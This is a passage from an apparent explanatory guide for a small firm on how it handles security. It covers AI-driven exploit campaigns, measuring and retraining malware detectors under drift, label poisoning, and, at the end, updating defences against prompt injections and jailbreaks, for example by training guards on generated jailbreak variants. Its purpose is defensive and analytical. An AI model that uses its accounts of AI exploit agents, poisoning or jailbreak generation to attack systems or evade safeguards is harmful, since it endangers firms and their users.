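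If losing $500,000 would bankrupt the firm, the rule would still cost $4,000 a quarter more than it saves on average, but a bankrupt firm can't recover the money in later quarters. At 2% a quarter, the chance of at least one such attack over five years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The rule would cut it to about 18%. Many owners would sensibly pay $9,000 a quarter for that, just as people buy insurance that costs more than its average payout.

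This argument could justify almost any expense if the firm applied it to every frightening claim, so the firm should use it only when there is a credible chance of an attack and the proposed rule would reduce that chance. The ransomware percentage did not establish either condition. The firm should also look for ways to make the loss recoverable, such as a backup that malware cannot reach, since this may be cheaper than years of false alarms. A backup cannot undo the harm if attackers publish customers' private data, because nobody can reliably recall the copies.

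### When waiting for an attack is too late

A firm that waits for evidence of repeated attacks is waiting for others to suffer losses, and it may be among the first victims itself. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* describes a campaign in August 2026 against customers of PaperCut, a maker of print-management software. The attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets. They went after hundreds of organisations, and a PaperCut customer who waited for repeated attacks could easily have been one of them.

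The attack system in Google's November report, exploit_agent, compared the code of web applications before and after a security fix, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and could run it without human approval. Google found the system on an exposed server and inferred from its activity that the operator was interested in French websites. This is evidence about one operator, but it shows that the release of a fix can itself lead to an attack. A firm that waits for a KEV entry before installing a fix on an internet-facing server may be too late.

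Rediff reports that Google found disclosures of flaws and their exploitation nearly doubled between January and August 2026, with 22 zero-days exploited in August. Better detection may explain some of the rise. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Nicolas Papernot, one of the worm's developers, says that AI companies choose which incidents to disclose, so outside researchers may not learn what attackers are doing until an attack is under way. He wants reporting to be mandatory.

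A firm can therefore act on a laboratory demonstration if its own test shows that it is exposed and a real attack would either spread faster than its staff could respond or do permanent damage. It can also prepare a response before deciding whether to use it. In the example, the firm could write the network rule now and run it for two weeks in a mode that records alarms without blocking anything or requiring staff to review each one. This would replace the guess of 50 false alarms a day with a measured number. If someone then confirmed an attack, the firm could switch on the tested rule within minutes.

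## Measuring how a malware detector loses accuracy

A small firm needs to know whether the current version of its malware detector still works. People review files the detector blocks but rarely those it lets through, so missed malware usually stays hidden until it does damage or someone else identifies it. The firm can estimate how much malware it is missing by testing the detector on labelled files newer than its training data, but a badly designed test can make a failing detector appear highly accurate.

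### How a file becomes a score

A detector works on features, numbers that describe a file. Static features come from reading the file without running it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset covering 3.2 million files, describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers. These include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, which of 76 telltale strings or patterns appear, and details of the digital signature. Behavioural features come from running the program in a sandbox and recording what it does, such as which processes it starts and which files it changes.

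Many detectors use a series of decision trees to turn a file's features into a score. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the file, then raises or lowers the score slightly. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The final score runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), and the detector flags any file that scores above a set threshold.

*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious program that a static detector missed. The detector, trained on files from 2019, gave the program a score of 0.36, far below its threshold of 0.983. The program belonged to a family (a group of related malware) that first appeared four months after the training data ended. In a sandbox, however, it behaved like three older families, and rules based on behaviour caught it.

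Malware authors who want to cause drift can easily change static features by adding unused code or compressing the file, but changing what the program does takes more work. Saul and colleagues cite evidence that some malware authors upload early versions to VirusTotal and revise them until no antivirus product flags them. Drift in harmless software may matter less. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) cites an earlier Android study in which harmless apps had very little effect on the loss of accuracy.

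Behavioural features have their own weaknesses. Malware that detects a sandbox may do nothing there, some programs crash before doing anything, and a single run can take five minutes or more.

### Why a random split flatters a detector

Researchers often test a model by cross-validation. They shuffle the data, divide it into ten parts, and test each part on a model trained on the other nine. If the malware was collected over several years, the model may train on samples newer than the ones it is tested on, which a detector in real use can never do. For example, it may train on a variant from 2016 and then be tested on a close relative from 2014.

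*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy detectors lose on newer apps, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It reported F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of malware that the detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are real). The F1 score is low if either is low. Drebin, a well-known detector, scored 0.91 in cross-validation. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, it scored 0.58. Another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

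Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- In each test period, the harmless and malicious files must come from the same dates. Otherwise the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by a programming interface that did not exist when the malware was written.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share the detector will meet in use.

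Researchers easily overlook an unrealistic share of malware in the test set because it doesn't change the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files. If half the test files are malicious, its F1 score is 0.97. If one in 1,000 is malicious, its F1 score falls to 0.64 because false alarms outnumber correct detections.

### Area under time

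A detector that is excellent in its first month may be poor by its twelfth, so one average over the whole test can mislead. Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score for each month and then take the area under the resulting curve, which they call area under time, or AUT:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the chosen score, usually F1, in month k, and N is the number of months. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. A detector with a perfect score every month would have an AUT of 1.

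Suppose a detector's F1 scores over four months are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so the AUT is 2.10 / 3 = 0.70. A steadier detector with scores of 0.75, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65 also has an AUT of 0.70. AUT alone would therefore not help a firm choose between them, even though a firm that retrains every two months should prefer the first, which starts higher, and one that retrains rarely should prefer the steadier one.

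Pendlebury and colleagues found the same pattern in real detectors. Over 24 months, they measured an AUT of 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features. The neural network scored highest overall, but Drebin did better in the first few months. An extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), compares Drebin with the neural network over test periods of different lengths, because the length can change which one scores higher. The firm should therefore calculate AUT over the time it expects to keep a version in use, and also check the monthly scores.

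### How far accuracy falls

The loss can be small over a few months. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, and they conclude that their features withstand a few weeks of drift. But they excluded files on which antivirus products gave no clear verdict, and those are probably among the hardest to classify.

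Joyce and colleagues also built a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had detected at first. In the ordinary test, a randomly chosen harmless file scored higher than a randomly chosen malicious one less than 1% of the time. With the challenge files, this happened 4.6% of the time. They emphasise a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that fall comes from the share of malware in each test rather than from evasion. Malware made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of the challenge test, and precision drops when malware is rarer. This also affects their score of 0.899 for new malware families, since less than 1% of the files in that test were malicious.

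The loss can become serious within a year. The F1 of Saul and colleagues' static detector fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over a year. Combining their monthly figures gives a miss rate of about 5% of malware in October 2019 and 17% in September 2020. New families were harder to catch, but about three-quarters of the September misses came from families in the training data, whose newer variants had changed, so testing only on new families would have overlooked most of the missed malware.

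The full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the static detector, the behavioural rules and a language model that reads the sandbox report. It kept its F1 at 0.975 without retraining. However, the language model that wrote the rules was trained years after the test files became public, so it may have seen them. As a check, the researchers wrote new rules from 2026 malware, and these caught 93.9% of 589 other samples from 2026. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation, but it does not show that the rules withstand drift, because the rules and test samples came from the same year.

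Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) cover a much longer period in *LAMDA*, with about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table gives average results for the detector with the highest F1 in the first two test periods.

| Test period | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
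| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.59 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.47 |

These numbers are a worst case, since nobody should run a detector for a decade without updating it. Results also varied widely from year to year. The more important finding for monitoring is that the detector missed far more malware while flagging fewer harmless apps, so a firm that judged it by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving.

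Regular updates may not prevent the decline. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten Android detectors that received newly labelled apps every month. F1 trended downward for all ten over the 30 months ending in December 2024. However, the paper found no monthly decline on two older datasets and only a mild one on a third. The rate of loss evidently depends on the data, so the firm can't rely on a published figure. This is especially true because these studies mostly cover Windows programs and Android apps, while the firm's detector checks packages and agent skills.

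### Whether the detector's confidence is reliable

Many firms save effort by having people check only the files the detector is unsure about. This works if most of the detector's mistakes are among those files. Herzog and colleagues built the AURORA framework to test whether most mistakes are there, and whether that stays true as the data changes.

The researchers simulated a team that could label between 50 and 400 apps a month. The detector with the highest F1 was never the one whose confidence best separated its mistakes from its correct verdicts at any of these budgets. When the researchers let each detector withhold its verdict on the apps where its confidence was lowest, F1 on the remaining apps fell for most detectors, although it should have risen.

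One method, CADE, treats an app as suspect if it lies far from the groups of apps in the training data. Its errors were concentrated among apps close to those groups, where its confidence was high. This would make sense if malware authors imitate harmless software, because a successful imitation resembles apps in the training data.

The results were better for Transcendent, which compares each new app with labelled examples of the class the detector has chosen and rejects the verdict if the app is unusual for that class. Withholding uncertain verdicts improved the results of all four versions tested, at every budget. Confidence can therefore be useful, but the firm has to check it for its own detector by having people review some confident verdicts each month. A team that reviews only uncertain files will miss the errors among the confident ones.

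### Noticing drift before the labels arrive

The firm may have to wait weeks for reliable labels. Joyce and colleagues looked up each file again at least 90 days after it first appeared, because antivirus verdicts change as vendors update their detections. Several methods are designed to detect drift sooner by using only the features.

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared three of them on batches of 50 Android samples:

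- A distribution test measures how similar the samples in one batch are to those in the previous batch, and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.
- Clustering sorts the samples from two neighbouring batches into groups and measures how compact and well separated the groups are. A sudden change in that measure from one pair of batches to the next counts as drift.
- A one-class model learns a boundary around most of the samples in one batch, then counts how many later samples fall outside it. A sharp change in the proportion counts as drift.

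The researchers retrained a classifier whenever a method flagged drift. The table gives results for a neural network at settings that balance accuracy against the number of retrainings.

| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Share of batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | None |
| When the distribution test reported drift | 93.8% | About 31% |
| When clustering reported drift | 94.8% | About 42% |
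| When the one-class model reported drift | 94.9% | About 35% |
| At every batch | 96.7% | Not applicable |

All three methods kept most of the benefit of constant retraining with far fewer retrainings. But Berruz Chungata and colleagues did not compare them with retraining at every third batch, which would have saved about as much work. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from detecting drift and how much from retraining fairly often.

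The experiment was also easier than the firm's task. The classifiers had to tell one malware family from another, with no harmless files in the data, and the samples dated from 2005 to 2020. The researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data, which they acknowledge gives an upper bound on performance.

Kalný and colleagues tried a rule-based method. They trained a small decision tree on each two-month period of EMBER2024, turned each tree into a list of rules, and measured how much each feature's importance changed from one period to the next. They then calculated the correlation between these changes and changes in accuracy in the following period, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

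The best average correlation was 0.419, for telling one malware family from another. For telling malware from harmless files, which is what a detector does, the strongest average was only −0.224. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another, so the same reading could mean that accuracy was about to rise or fall. The measures worked even less well over two-week periods. For comparison, the share of verdicts that Transcendent rejected had an average correlation of 0.230 in the family-against-family task.

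Neither 2026 study gives a false-alarm rate for its drift signals. Measuring one requires knowing when drift occurred, which nobody knows for real malware. In theory, if the firm sets the distribution test to react to differences that chance would produce 5% of the time, it should expect a false alarm on about one unchanged batch in 20. The test will also react to real but harmless changes, such as a week in which the agent downloads unusually many web libraries.

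A test that compares each batch only with the one before it may miss slow drift, because the difference between consecutive batches can stay too small to detect even if the data changes completely over a year. The firm should therefore also compare new files with the detector's original training data. Given the evidence so far, a drift signal justifies labeling some recent files but not retraining automatically.

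### Why the number of alarms hides the failure

The number of alarms a detector raises includes false alarms and leaves out missed malware, though it may seem simpler to track. Suppose a detector scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. If it catches 95% of the malware and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 950 true alarms and 999 false ones, or 1,949 in total, and misses 50 malicious files.

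Now suppose drift cuts the share it catches to 70%, while the false-positive rate stays the same.

| | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 950 | 700 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| All alarms | 1,949 | 1,699 |
| Missed malware | 50 | 300 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 49% | 41% |

Missed malware has increased sixfold, but the number of alarms has fallen by only 13%, a drop that a quiet week could easily produce. If the false-positive rate also rose from 0.1% to 0.125%, the extra false alarms would almost exactly replace the lost true ones, and the total would barely change.

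Testing the detector on known malware is a far more efficient way to measure lost accuracy than checking a random sample of the files that passed. After drift, about one passed file in 3,300 is malicious, so a team that examined 1,000 of them would probably find none. If the firm instead collects 200 recently confirmed malicious files that the detector has not trained on, a healthy detector should catch about 190 and the weakened one about 140. With only 20 files, the expected numbers are 19 and 14, and chance could obscure the difference.

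### Measurements that should prompt a closer look

The most useful measurement is the monthly detection rate on new, confirmed malware. If the firm expects to detect 190 of 200 samples, a result below 180 would rarely happen by chance and justifies an investigation. The firm should count new and known malware families separately, because either can cause the rate to fall. Public samples are mostly malware that somebody has already caught, so a test that uses them probably overstates how well the detector handles evasive files.

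The firm can find some of the evasive files by keeping the hashes of everything the detector passes and looking them up again after 30 days. Joyce and colleagues found their challenge files in much the same way. They counted a file as malicious only if at least five antivirus products with no known ties to each other flagged it, which is a sensible rule for the firm too. If the agent installed even one such file, the firm should check the machine immediately, whatever the average detection rate.

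The firm also needs a monthly sample of recent harmless packages, since an increase in false alarms may mean ordinary software has changed. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 packages should produce about one false alarm. Five or more would be a strong sign that the rate has risen, but confirming a smaller increase would take a much larger sample.

Three other changes are worth investigating before labels arrive: a persistent difference from the training data in a distribution test, a rise in the share of files with uncertain scores, and more frequent disagreement between static and behavioural detectors. The firm should first rule out a fault in its own tools, such as a sandbox that has started producing empty reports, and then label a sample of the files responsible. If most of the missed malware belongs to one family, a signature can block the known variants while the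 firm decides whether to retrain.

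## Retraining a detector without forgetting or being misled

To retrain its detector, the small firm collects recent files, selects and labels some of them, trains a new version, compares it with the current one, and accepts or rejects it. The new version can be worse than the current one because it no longer recognises older malware or because it learned from wrong labels, some of which an attacker may have planted.

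The firm should collect files that the current detector passed as well as those it flagged, because a training set built only from flagged files would leave out everything the detector misses. It also needs recent harmless packages from its own systems, since a malware feed may contain none. It should record the source and date of every file so that, if a source later turns out to be compromised, it can remove that source's files and retrain.

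### Choosing which files to label

Expert labels are scarce. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one analyst can review about 80 files a day. Active learning tries to make the most of that time by having the current model rank the unlabelled files, so that experts label only those from which the next version should learn most. These are usually the files the model is least sure about, or those least like its training data.

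When Amalapuram and colleagues picked the files farthest from the stored examples, most were harmless, probably because harmless files outnumber malware and also change over time. Training on them biased the detector towards calling files harmless. The researchers got better results by picking the files closest to the stored examples, half for their closeness to harmless examples and half for their closeness to malicious ones. With this method, however, malware that differs from all the stored examples is unlikely to reach the analyst.

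Choosing retraining files at random may work about as well as more complex methods. Saul and colleagues report that the paper introducing BODMAS, a dataset of about 134,000 Windows programs, found this when comparing ways to select files for monthly retraining. The firm should therefore pick at least some of each month's files at random. A random sample also shows how often the detector is wrong on ordinary files, which a sample of only hard cases cannot show.

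### Labels that the model assigns itself

With self-assigned labels, the current model labels new files and the next version trains on those labels. This takes no analyst time, but it can reinforce the model's mistakes. If the model labels a malicious file as harmless, the next version trains on that error and will be more likely to pass similar files. A common safeguard is to use only high-confidence labels, but this fails when the model assigns wrong labels with high confidence, as Herzog and colleagues found with CADE.

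Amalapuram and colleagues' method, SEED, is more cautious. For each unlabelled file, it looks for a similar labelled file among those it has stored and trains the model to give both similar verdicts. If no stored file is similar enough, it leaves the unlabelled file out. In the BODMAS tests, loosening the similarity limit cut the average number of files left out in the later months from 2,511 to 126, but the detection score fell from 0.810 to 0.780. The strictest limit was not the best on a set of Android apps, so a firm has to tune the limit. A strict limit would not stop malware that closely imitates a harmless program, because SEED would pair the malware with that program.

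### Learning new malware without losing the old

A neural network uses the same weights to recognise old and new malware, so adjusting them to reduce errors on new files can make it worse at recognising older ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

Forgetting matters because old malware can return. Individual files go out of use quickly, but Amalapuram and colleagues argue that families persist, change and reappear, because malware writers reuse code and new variants keep much of the old structure. One example is the program that Saul and colleagues' static detector missed, which behaved like three older families. A model tuned only to the latest malware can lose the patterns that later malware reuses. It can also forget older harmless software and flag it as malicious. If attackers learn that a detector no longer recognises an old program, they can use that program again.

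The training method determines how much the model is likely to forget.

| Method | What the new version trains on | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All stored files and the new ones | The most computing and storage | A few new files may have little influence among many old ones |
| Fine-tuning | Only the new files, starting from the current model | The least computing | Forgetting |
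| Replay | The new files and a sample of stored ones | Between the two | The sample may leave out a family, or repeat a wrong label |

A small firm with a modest collection of files may well be able to retrain its detector on all of them, in which case it gains little from replay. Replay is more useful when the collection is very large or when privacy rules prevent the firm from keeping everything.

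Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's verdicts are. Replay can combine the loss on new files with the loss on stored ones:

L = (1 − λ) × L(new) + λ × L(stored)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the model learns only from new files, which is plain fine-tuning, and at 1 it ignores them. Suppose training could produce either of two versions, and the loss is the error rate. Version A misclassifies 2% of new files and 12% of stored files, while version B misclassifies 6% of new files and 4% of stored files.

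With λ = 0.2, the combined error is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.0% for A and 5.6% for B, so training favours A. With λ = 0.5, it is 7% for A and 5% for B, so training favours B. The errors are equal at λ = 1/3. A weight of 1/3 is sensible if the firm expects about a third of next month's files to resemble the stored ones, because the combined error then estimates next month's error. A firm that considers missed old malware especially harmful should set λ higher.

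SEED has no explicit weight between new and stored files, but the mix of files in each training step has a similar effect. If every file counts equally, a batch of 64 new files and 32 stored ones gives λ = 1/3. No weight can protect a family that is missing from the store, so the firm should keep some examples of each family rather than a purely random sample, which could consist mostly of the largest families.

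To further limit forgetting, SEED records the directions in which the weights moved while the model was learning earlier malware. During later training, it removes the part of each adjustment that lies along those directions, so new learning interferes less with what the model has already learned.

Older methods that retain what a detector learned about past malware do not always do well on new malware. Amalapuram and colleagues tested several of these methods on AndroZoo, a collection of about 100,000 Android apps from 2019 to 2021, with labels for every training file. They scored each method by area under time, based on the area under the precision-recall curve for malware. CBRS, a replay method that balances the classes in its store, scored 0.925 on malware from the first year. This was the highest score of any method, so a firm that tested only for forgetting would have chosen CBRS, but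 it scored only 0.781 on malware from the next two years. A-GEM, which uses stored examples to correct the direction of each adjustment, scored 0.901 on the first year and 0.938 on the next two.

### How far a hundred labels a month can go

Amalapuram and colleagues tested SEED on BODMAS, AndroZoo and APIGraph, a set of about 320,000 Android apps from 2012 to 2018. SEED started with labels for 20% of the files from an initial period, which was five months for BODMAS, a year for AndroZoo and 35 months for APIGraph. An analyst then labelled 100 files a month.

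The main comparison was with HCL, which trains a model to place similar files close together and different ones far apart. HCL normally needs labels for all the early files, so the researchers also ran it with labels for 20% of them. The table gives scores for malware from the later months.

| Dataset | HCL, all early files labelled | HCL, 20% labelled | SEED, 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
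| AndroZoo | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |
| APIGraph | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.930 |

With few early labels, SEED beat HCL by 32% on BODMAS and by just over 9% on AndroZoo, but lost to it on APIGraph. The researchers attribute the loss to APIGraph's features, which already bring out the similarities between related malware and so suit HCL. They describe SEED's performance there as comparable to HCL's, but by their own statistical test, chance would produce a difference as large as HCL's lead only about 1% of the time. For SEED's lead on BODMAS, the figure is 5.4%, so that advantage is less certain. Each result averages only three runs, so none of these tests is strong evidence.

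SEED helps most when labels are very scarce. On AndroZoo, with 50 labels a month, it scored 0.839 and the 20% version of HCL scored 0.536. With 250 labels, the scores were 0.878 and 0.847. The printed results for that version of HCL are identical in every column at 100 and 200 labels, which may be a copying error, so the comparison at those budgets needs checking. On BODMAS, extra labels barely helped SEED, whose score rose from 0.793 with 50 a month to 0.810 with 250. A firm should therefore measure how much extra labels help before paying for them.

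SEED kept detecting early malware about as well as HCL with every file labelled on all three datasets. But it stored every labelled file from the initial period, so the tests don't show how well it would work with a small store. Labelling those early files also takes a lot of work. If the months in BODMAS are of similar size, 20% of five months' training files is roughly 8,000 files, or about 100 days' work for one analyst. On both Android datasets, A-GEM with every file labelled scored higher than SEED, at 0.938 and 0.965, so using fewer labels can still mean missing more malware.

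### A quick response followed by full retraining

A firm that waits for enough examples to retrain properly may have no defence against a new malware family in the meantime. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) describes a system that responds after about ten examples and retrains after 100. The system sorts Windows malware into families but does not decide whether a file is malicious.

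FARM reduces each file to 32 numbers, which act as its position on a map. It learns the map from groups of three files, two from the same family and one from a different family. The loss for each group is

max(0, D(same) − D(different) + α)

where D(same) is the squared distance between the two related files, D(different) is the squared distance from one of them to the unrelated file, and α is a required margin. Suppose, for illustration, that the margin is 1, D(same) is 0.5 and D(different) is 1.2. The loss is then 0.3, and training moves the files until D(different) exceeds D(same) by at least 1.

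Families form clusters on this map. FARM sets aside any file that lies too far from every known cluster. When at least ten of these files lie close together, it treats their average position as the centre of a new group. Later files that land nearest to that centre join the group without any change to the model. Once the group has 100 files, FARM retrains the model on these and the original training data. Most of the 100 need no manual label, because FARM uses its own group assignments as labels.

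Guldemir and colleagues trained FARM on 4,000 files from eight families, then introduced eight new families one at a time, each with 500 files. FARM recognised 84% of the new files as unfamiliar. With the ten-file response, its average F1 score on the new families was 0.85. Precision was about 0.97, so FARM seldom assigned a file to a new family by mistake, but it missed more than a fifth of the files that belonged to those families. Retraining raised the average F1 to 0.94, although FARM did slightly worse on one family, virut.

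In a comparison with FARM, CADE found more of the unfamiliar files, with a recall of 0.96 against 0.84. But a larger share of its alerts were false, with a precision of 0.64 against FARM's 0.84. CADE could still be the better choice if missing a new family is much worse than a false alert.

FARM did worst on vobfus, a family that often installs malware from two of the families in the training data. It set aside only 98 of the 500 vobfus files and took the rest for known malware. The quick ten-file response reached an F1 of about 0.6, and retraining raised it to 0.99. The quick response is therefore weakest when a new family closely resembles an old one. This confusion might do little harm in a detector, because the file would still count as malicious, but mistaking new malware for harmless software would let it through.

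The test conditions were favourable, with no harmless files and no packed malware, which is compressed or encrypted to hide its contents. Introducing one family at a time also kept the groups from mixing, so FARM's own assignments would probably contain more errors in ordinary use. Guldemir and colleagues did not measure forgetting over a long series of updates. Their results are stronger evidence for the two-stage approach than for FARM as a ready-made detector.

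### Rules that need less retraining

A firm can also retrain less often if it uses features that change slowly. Trident, a system by Saul and colleagues, combines a static detector, behavioural rules and a language model. Without retraining, it was about as accurate as a static detector retrained every month. For the monthly updates, the researchers labelled a random 1% of the previous month's files. The table gives averages over the year of tests on BODMAS.

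| System | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static detector, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static detector, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident, never retrained | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Monthly expert labelling took little work in this test, although Saul and colleagues emphasise the burden. Labelling 1% of the roughly 6,600 files a month means labelling about 66, which is less than a day's work at 80 a day. Trident also needs a sandbox report for every file, which at five minutes each would take 550 hours of machine time a month. The researchers suggest using tools that need less machine time for the easy files. They kept the original static detector inside Trident, so the comparison doesn't show how well Trident would work with a retrained one.

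The rules have an advantage over a neural network because the firm can add one for new malware without changing the others, which still catch what they caught before. But each new rule can add false alarms, so the firm still has to test the whole set.

### Planted files and copied labels

If a shared feed takes its labels from antivirus products, an attacker can try to poison it by misleading those products. When vendors copy one another's verdicts, misleading one product may be enough. Suppose a feed labels a file malicious once five products flag it, but four of them usually copy the fifth. One false verdict can then look like five independent ones, and every detector trained on the feed may learn to block a harmless program.

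Joyce and colleagues' rule of counting only products with no known ties reduces this risk, but these products may still make the same mistake if they all use similar features. A better check is a different kind of evidence, such as a sandbox report, confirmation from the software's publisher or an analyst's examination.

Waiting before trusting a label also helps, because antivirus verdicts can take weeks or months to settle. This matters particularly for replay, which reuses stored files and so repeats any mistakes in their labels. Amalapuram and colleagues tested a delay by deliberately flipping labels. The table shows scores on later malware in APIGraph when SEED started with 5% of the early files labelled.

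| Labels flipped | Files stored at once | Stored after 1 month | Stored after 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.902 | 0.887 |
| 40% | 0.359 | 0.893 | 0.875 |
| 80% | 0.076 | 0.877 | 0.852 |

The recovery looks large, but the method assumes that labels become more accurate during the delay. The experiment measures the benefit of more accurate labels but doesn't test how often waiting produces them. Waiting 11 months was worse than waiting one, perhaps because the detector went without recent examples for longer. A one-month delay made almost no difference on the BODMAS dataset when 10% of labels were flipped.

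The experiment also modelled unreliable labels in general, not a deliberate attack. An attacker would choose which files to mislabel, and might need only a few to get a particular program past the detector. The detector's average score could stay high even though it missed that program. A delay also offers little protection against planted labels that nobody has a reason to correct.

Limiting how many files come from each source reduces how many any one attacker can plant. If the firm adds 1,000 files a month and takes at most 5% from one source, someone who controls that source can plant no more than 50. The firm should apply the limit to the original supplier, because several feeds may repeat the same submissions. Fifty files could still do harm, especially in a system like FARM, where ten similar files can create a new group. A person should examine each new group before the system acts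 on it.

These checks need not delay an urgent response. The firm can immediately block a newly reported file by its hash and keep the file out of the training data until its label has settled. If the report is wrong, the firm can remove the hash from its blocklist without having to retrain the model.

### Accepting or rejecting the new version

The firm needs a fixed test set that neither version has trained on, with labels that people have checked carefully. It should include older malware families and the harmless software the firm relies on. The firm should store the set where the training process and outside feeds cannot change it, because an attacker who could alter both the training data and the test could hide the damage. Each month, the firm should also test both versions on files newer than the training data, since a fixed set goes out of date.

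The firm has to keep its results for old and new malware separate. Suppose it tests both versions on 400 older malicious files and 400 recent ones.

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Older malware caught | 388 of 400 | 356 of 400 |
| Recent malware caught | 300 of 400 | 372 of 400 |
| All malware caught | 86% | 91% |

The new version looks better overall, but it misses 44 older files, while the current version misses 12. The firm could raise λ and retrain. It could also run both versions and block any file that either one flags, if it can accept the false alarms of both. If the 32 additional misses come from one family, adding examples of that family to the store may be enough.

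Passing a test is weaker evidence when the firm has used the same test to choose what to keep. Saul and colleagues kept only behavioural rules that flagged none of 7,006 harmless files. On harmless files from later months, the rules together flagged an average of 1.6%. Harmless software may have changed, but choosing from 13,998 candidate rules would also have favoured some that passed by luck. The firm should tune a new version of its detector on one set of files and base its final decision on another. If the firm keeps adjusting the detector until it passes the final test, it needs a fresh set of files for that decision.

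Correcting a false alarm can weaken a detector. Suppose a detector blocks a legitimate deployment tool, and the firm adds many copies of the tool to the training data as harmless examples. The model may learn to treat certain strings in the tool as strong evidence that a program is harmless. An attacker could then add those strings to malware without changing what it does, and the detector might let through a wide range of malicious programs. The firm could miss this weakness because the false alarm would be gone and tests on ordinary malware would not reveal it.

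A narrower correction is to allow the file's exact hash, though the firm has to update the hash with each release of the tool. If the model has to change, the firm should copy strings from the tool into known malicious files on an isolated machine and check that the new model still flags them. If it doesn't, the firm should reject the new model and keep the hash exception.

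## Updating language models against new prompt attacks

Even a well-trained malware detector does little to protect the small firm's coding agent from an attack written as ordinary sentences on a web page. The firm has other defences against such text and has to decide which to change when somebody finds a new attack.

Research on this problem covers both prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. Most studies of fast updates deal with jailbreaks. Their results may overstate how well such updates work against injections, because an instruction like "delete the temporary file when you finish" can be harmless in one document and an attack in another.

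### How quickly each layer can change

| Layer | What changes | Rough time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rule | A pattern that blocks matching text | Minutes to hours | Rewording the attack can defeat it |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions to the model | Minutes to hours | The model may not follow them |
| Guard model | A separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs | Days to a week | It can miss unfamiliar attacks and block harmless text |
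| The model's own training | The model's weights | Months | Usually only the developer can do it |

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks. A separate guard can catch up much sooner. The small firm can change its rules, prompt and guard itself, but it will mostly have to wait for a new version of the model to get better training.

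Small details of a prompt can greatly affect how well it protects a model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two kinds of added instructions on Google's Gemini 2.0. A description of injection attacks placed before the untrusted text barely helped, while a warning after the text not to reveal private information worked much better. However, the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wanted it to.

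### Training a guard on variants of one attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an early study of fast updates, tested how much a defence could gain from a single example of a new attack. The researchers gave the defence one or more successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model summarised how each example worked and wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers then trained a guard on these variants, mixed with harmless queries.

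After retraining on one example of each attack strategy, the guard cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions, such as the same trick with a different cipher, by 93.6%. Altering the strategy therefore left attackers with 6.4% of the original success rate instead of 0.4%, or 16 times as much.

Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated variants. Filter rules written by a language model also stopped most attacks of the same kind, but did much worse than the guard on altered versions.

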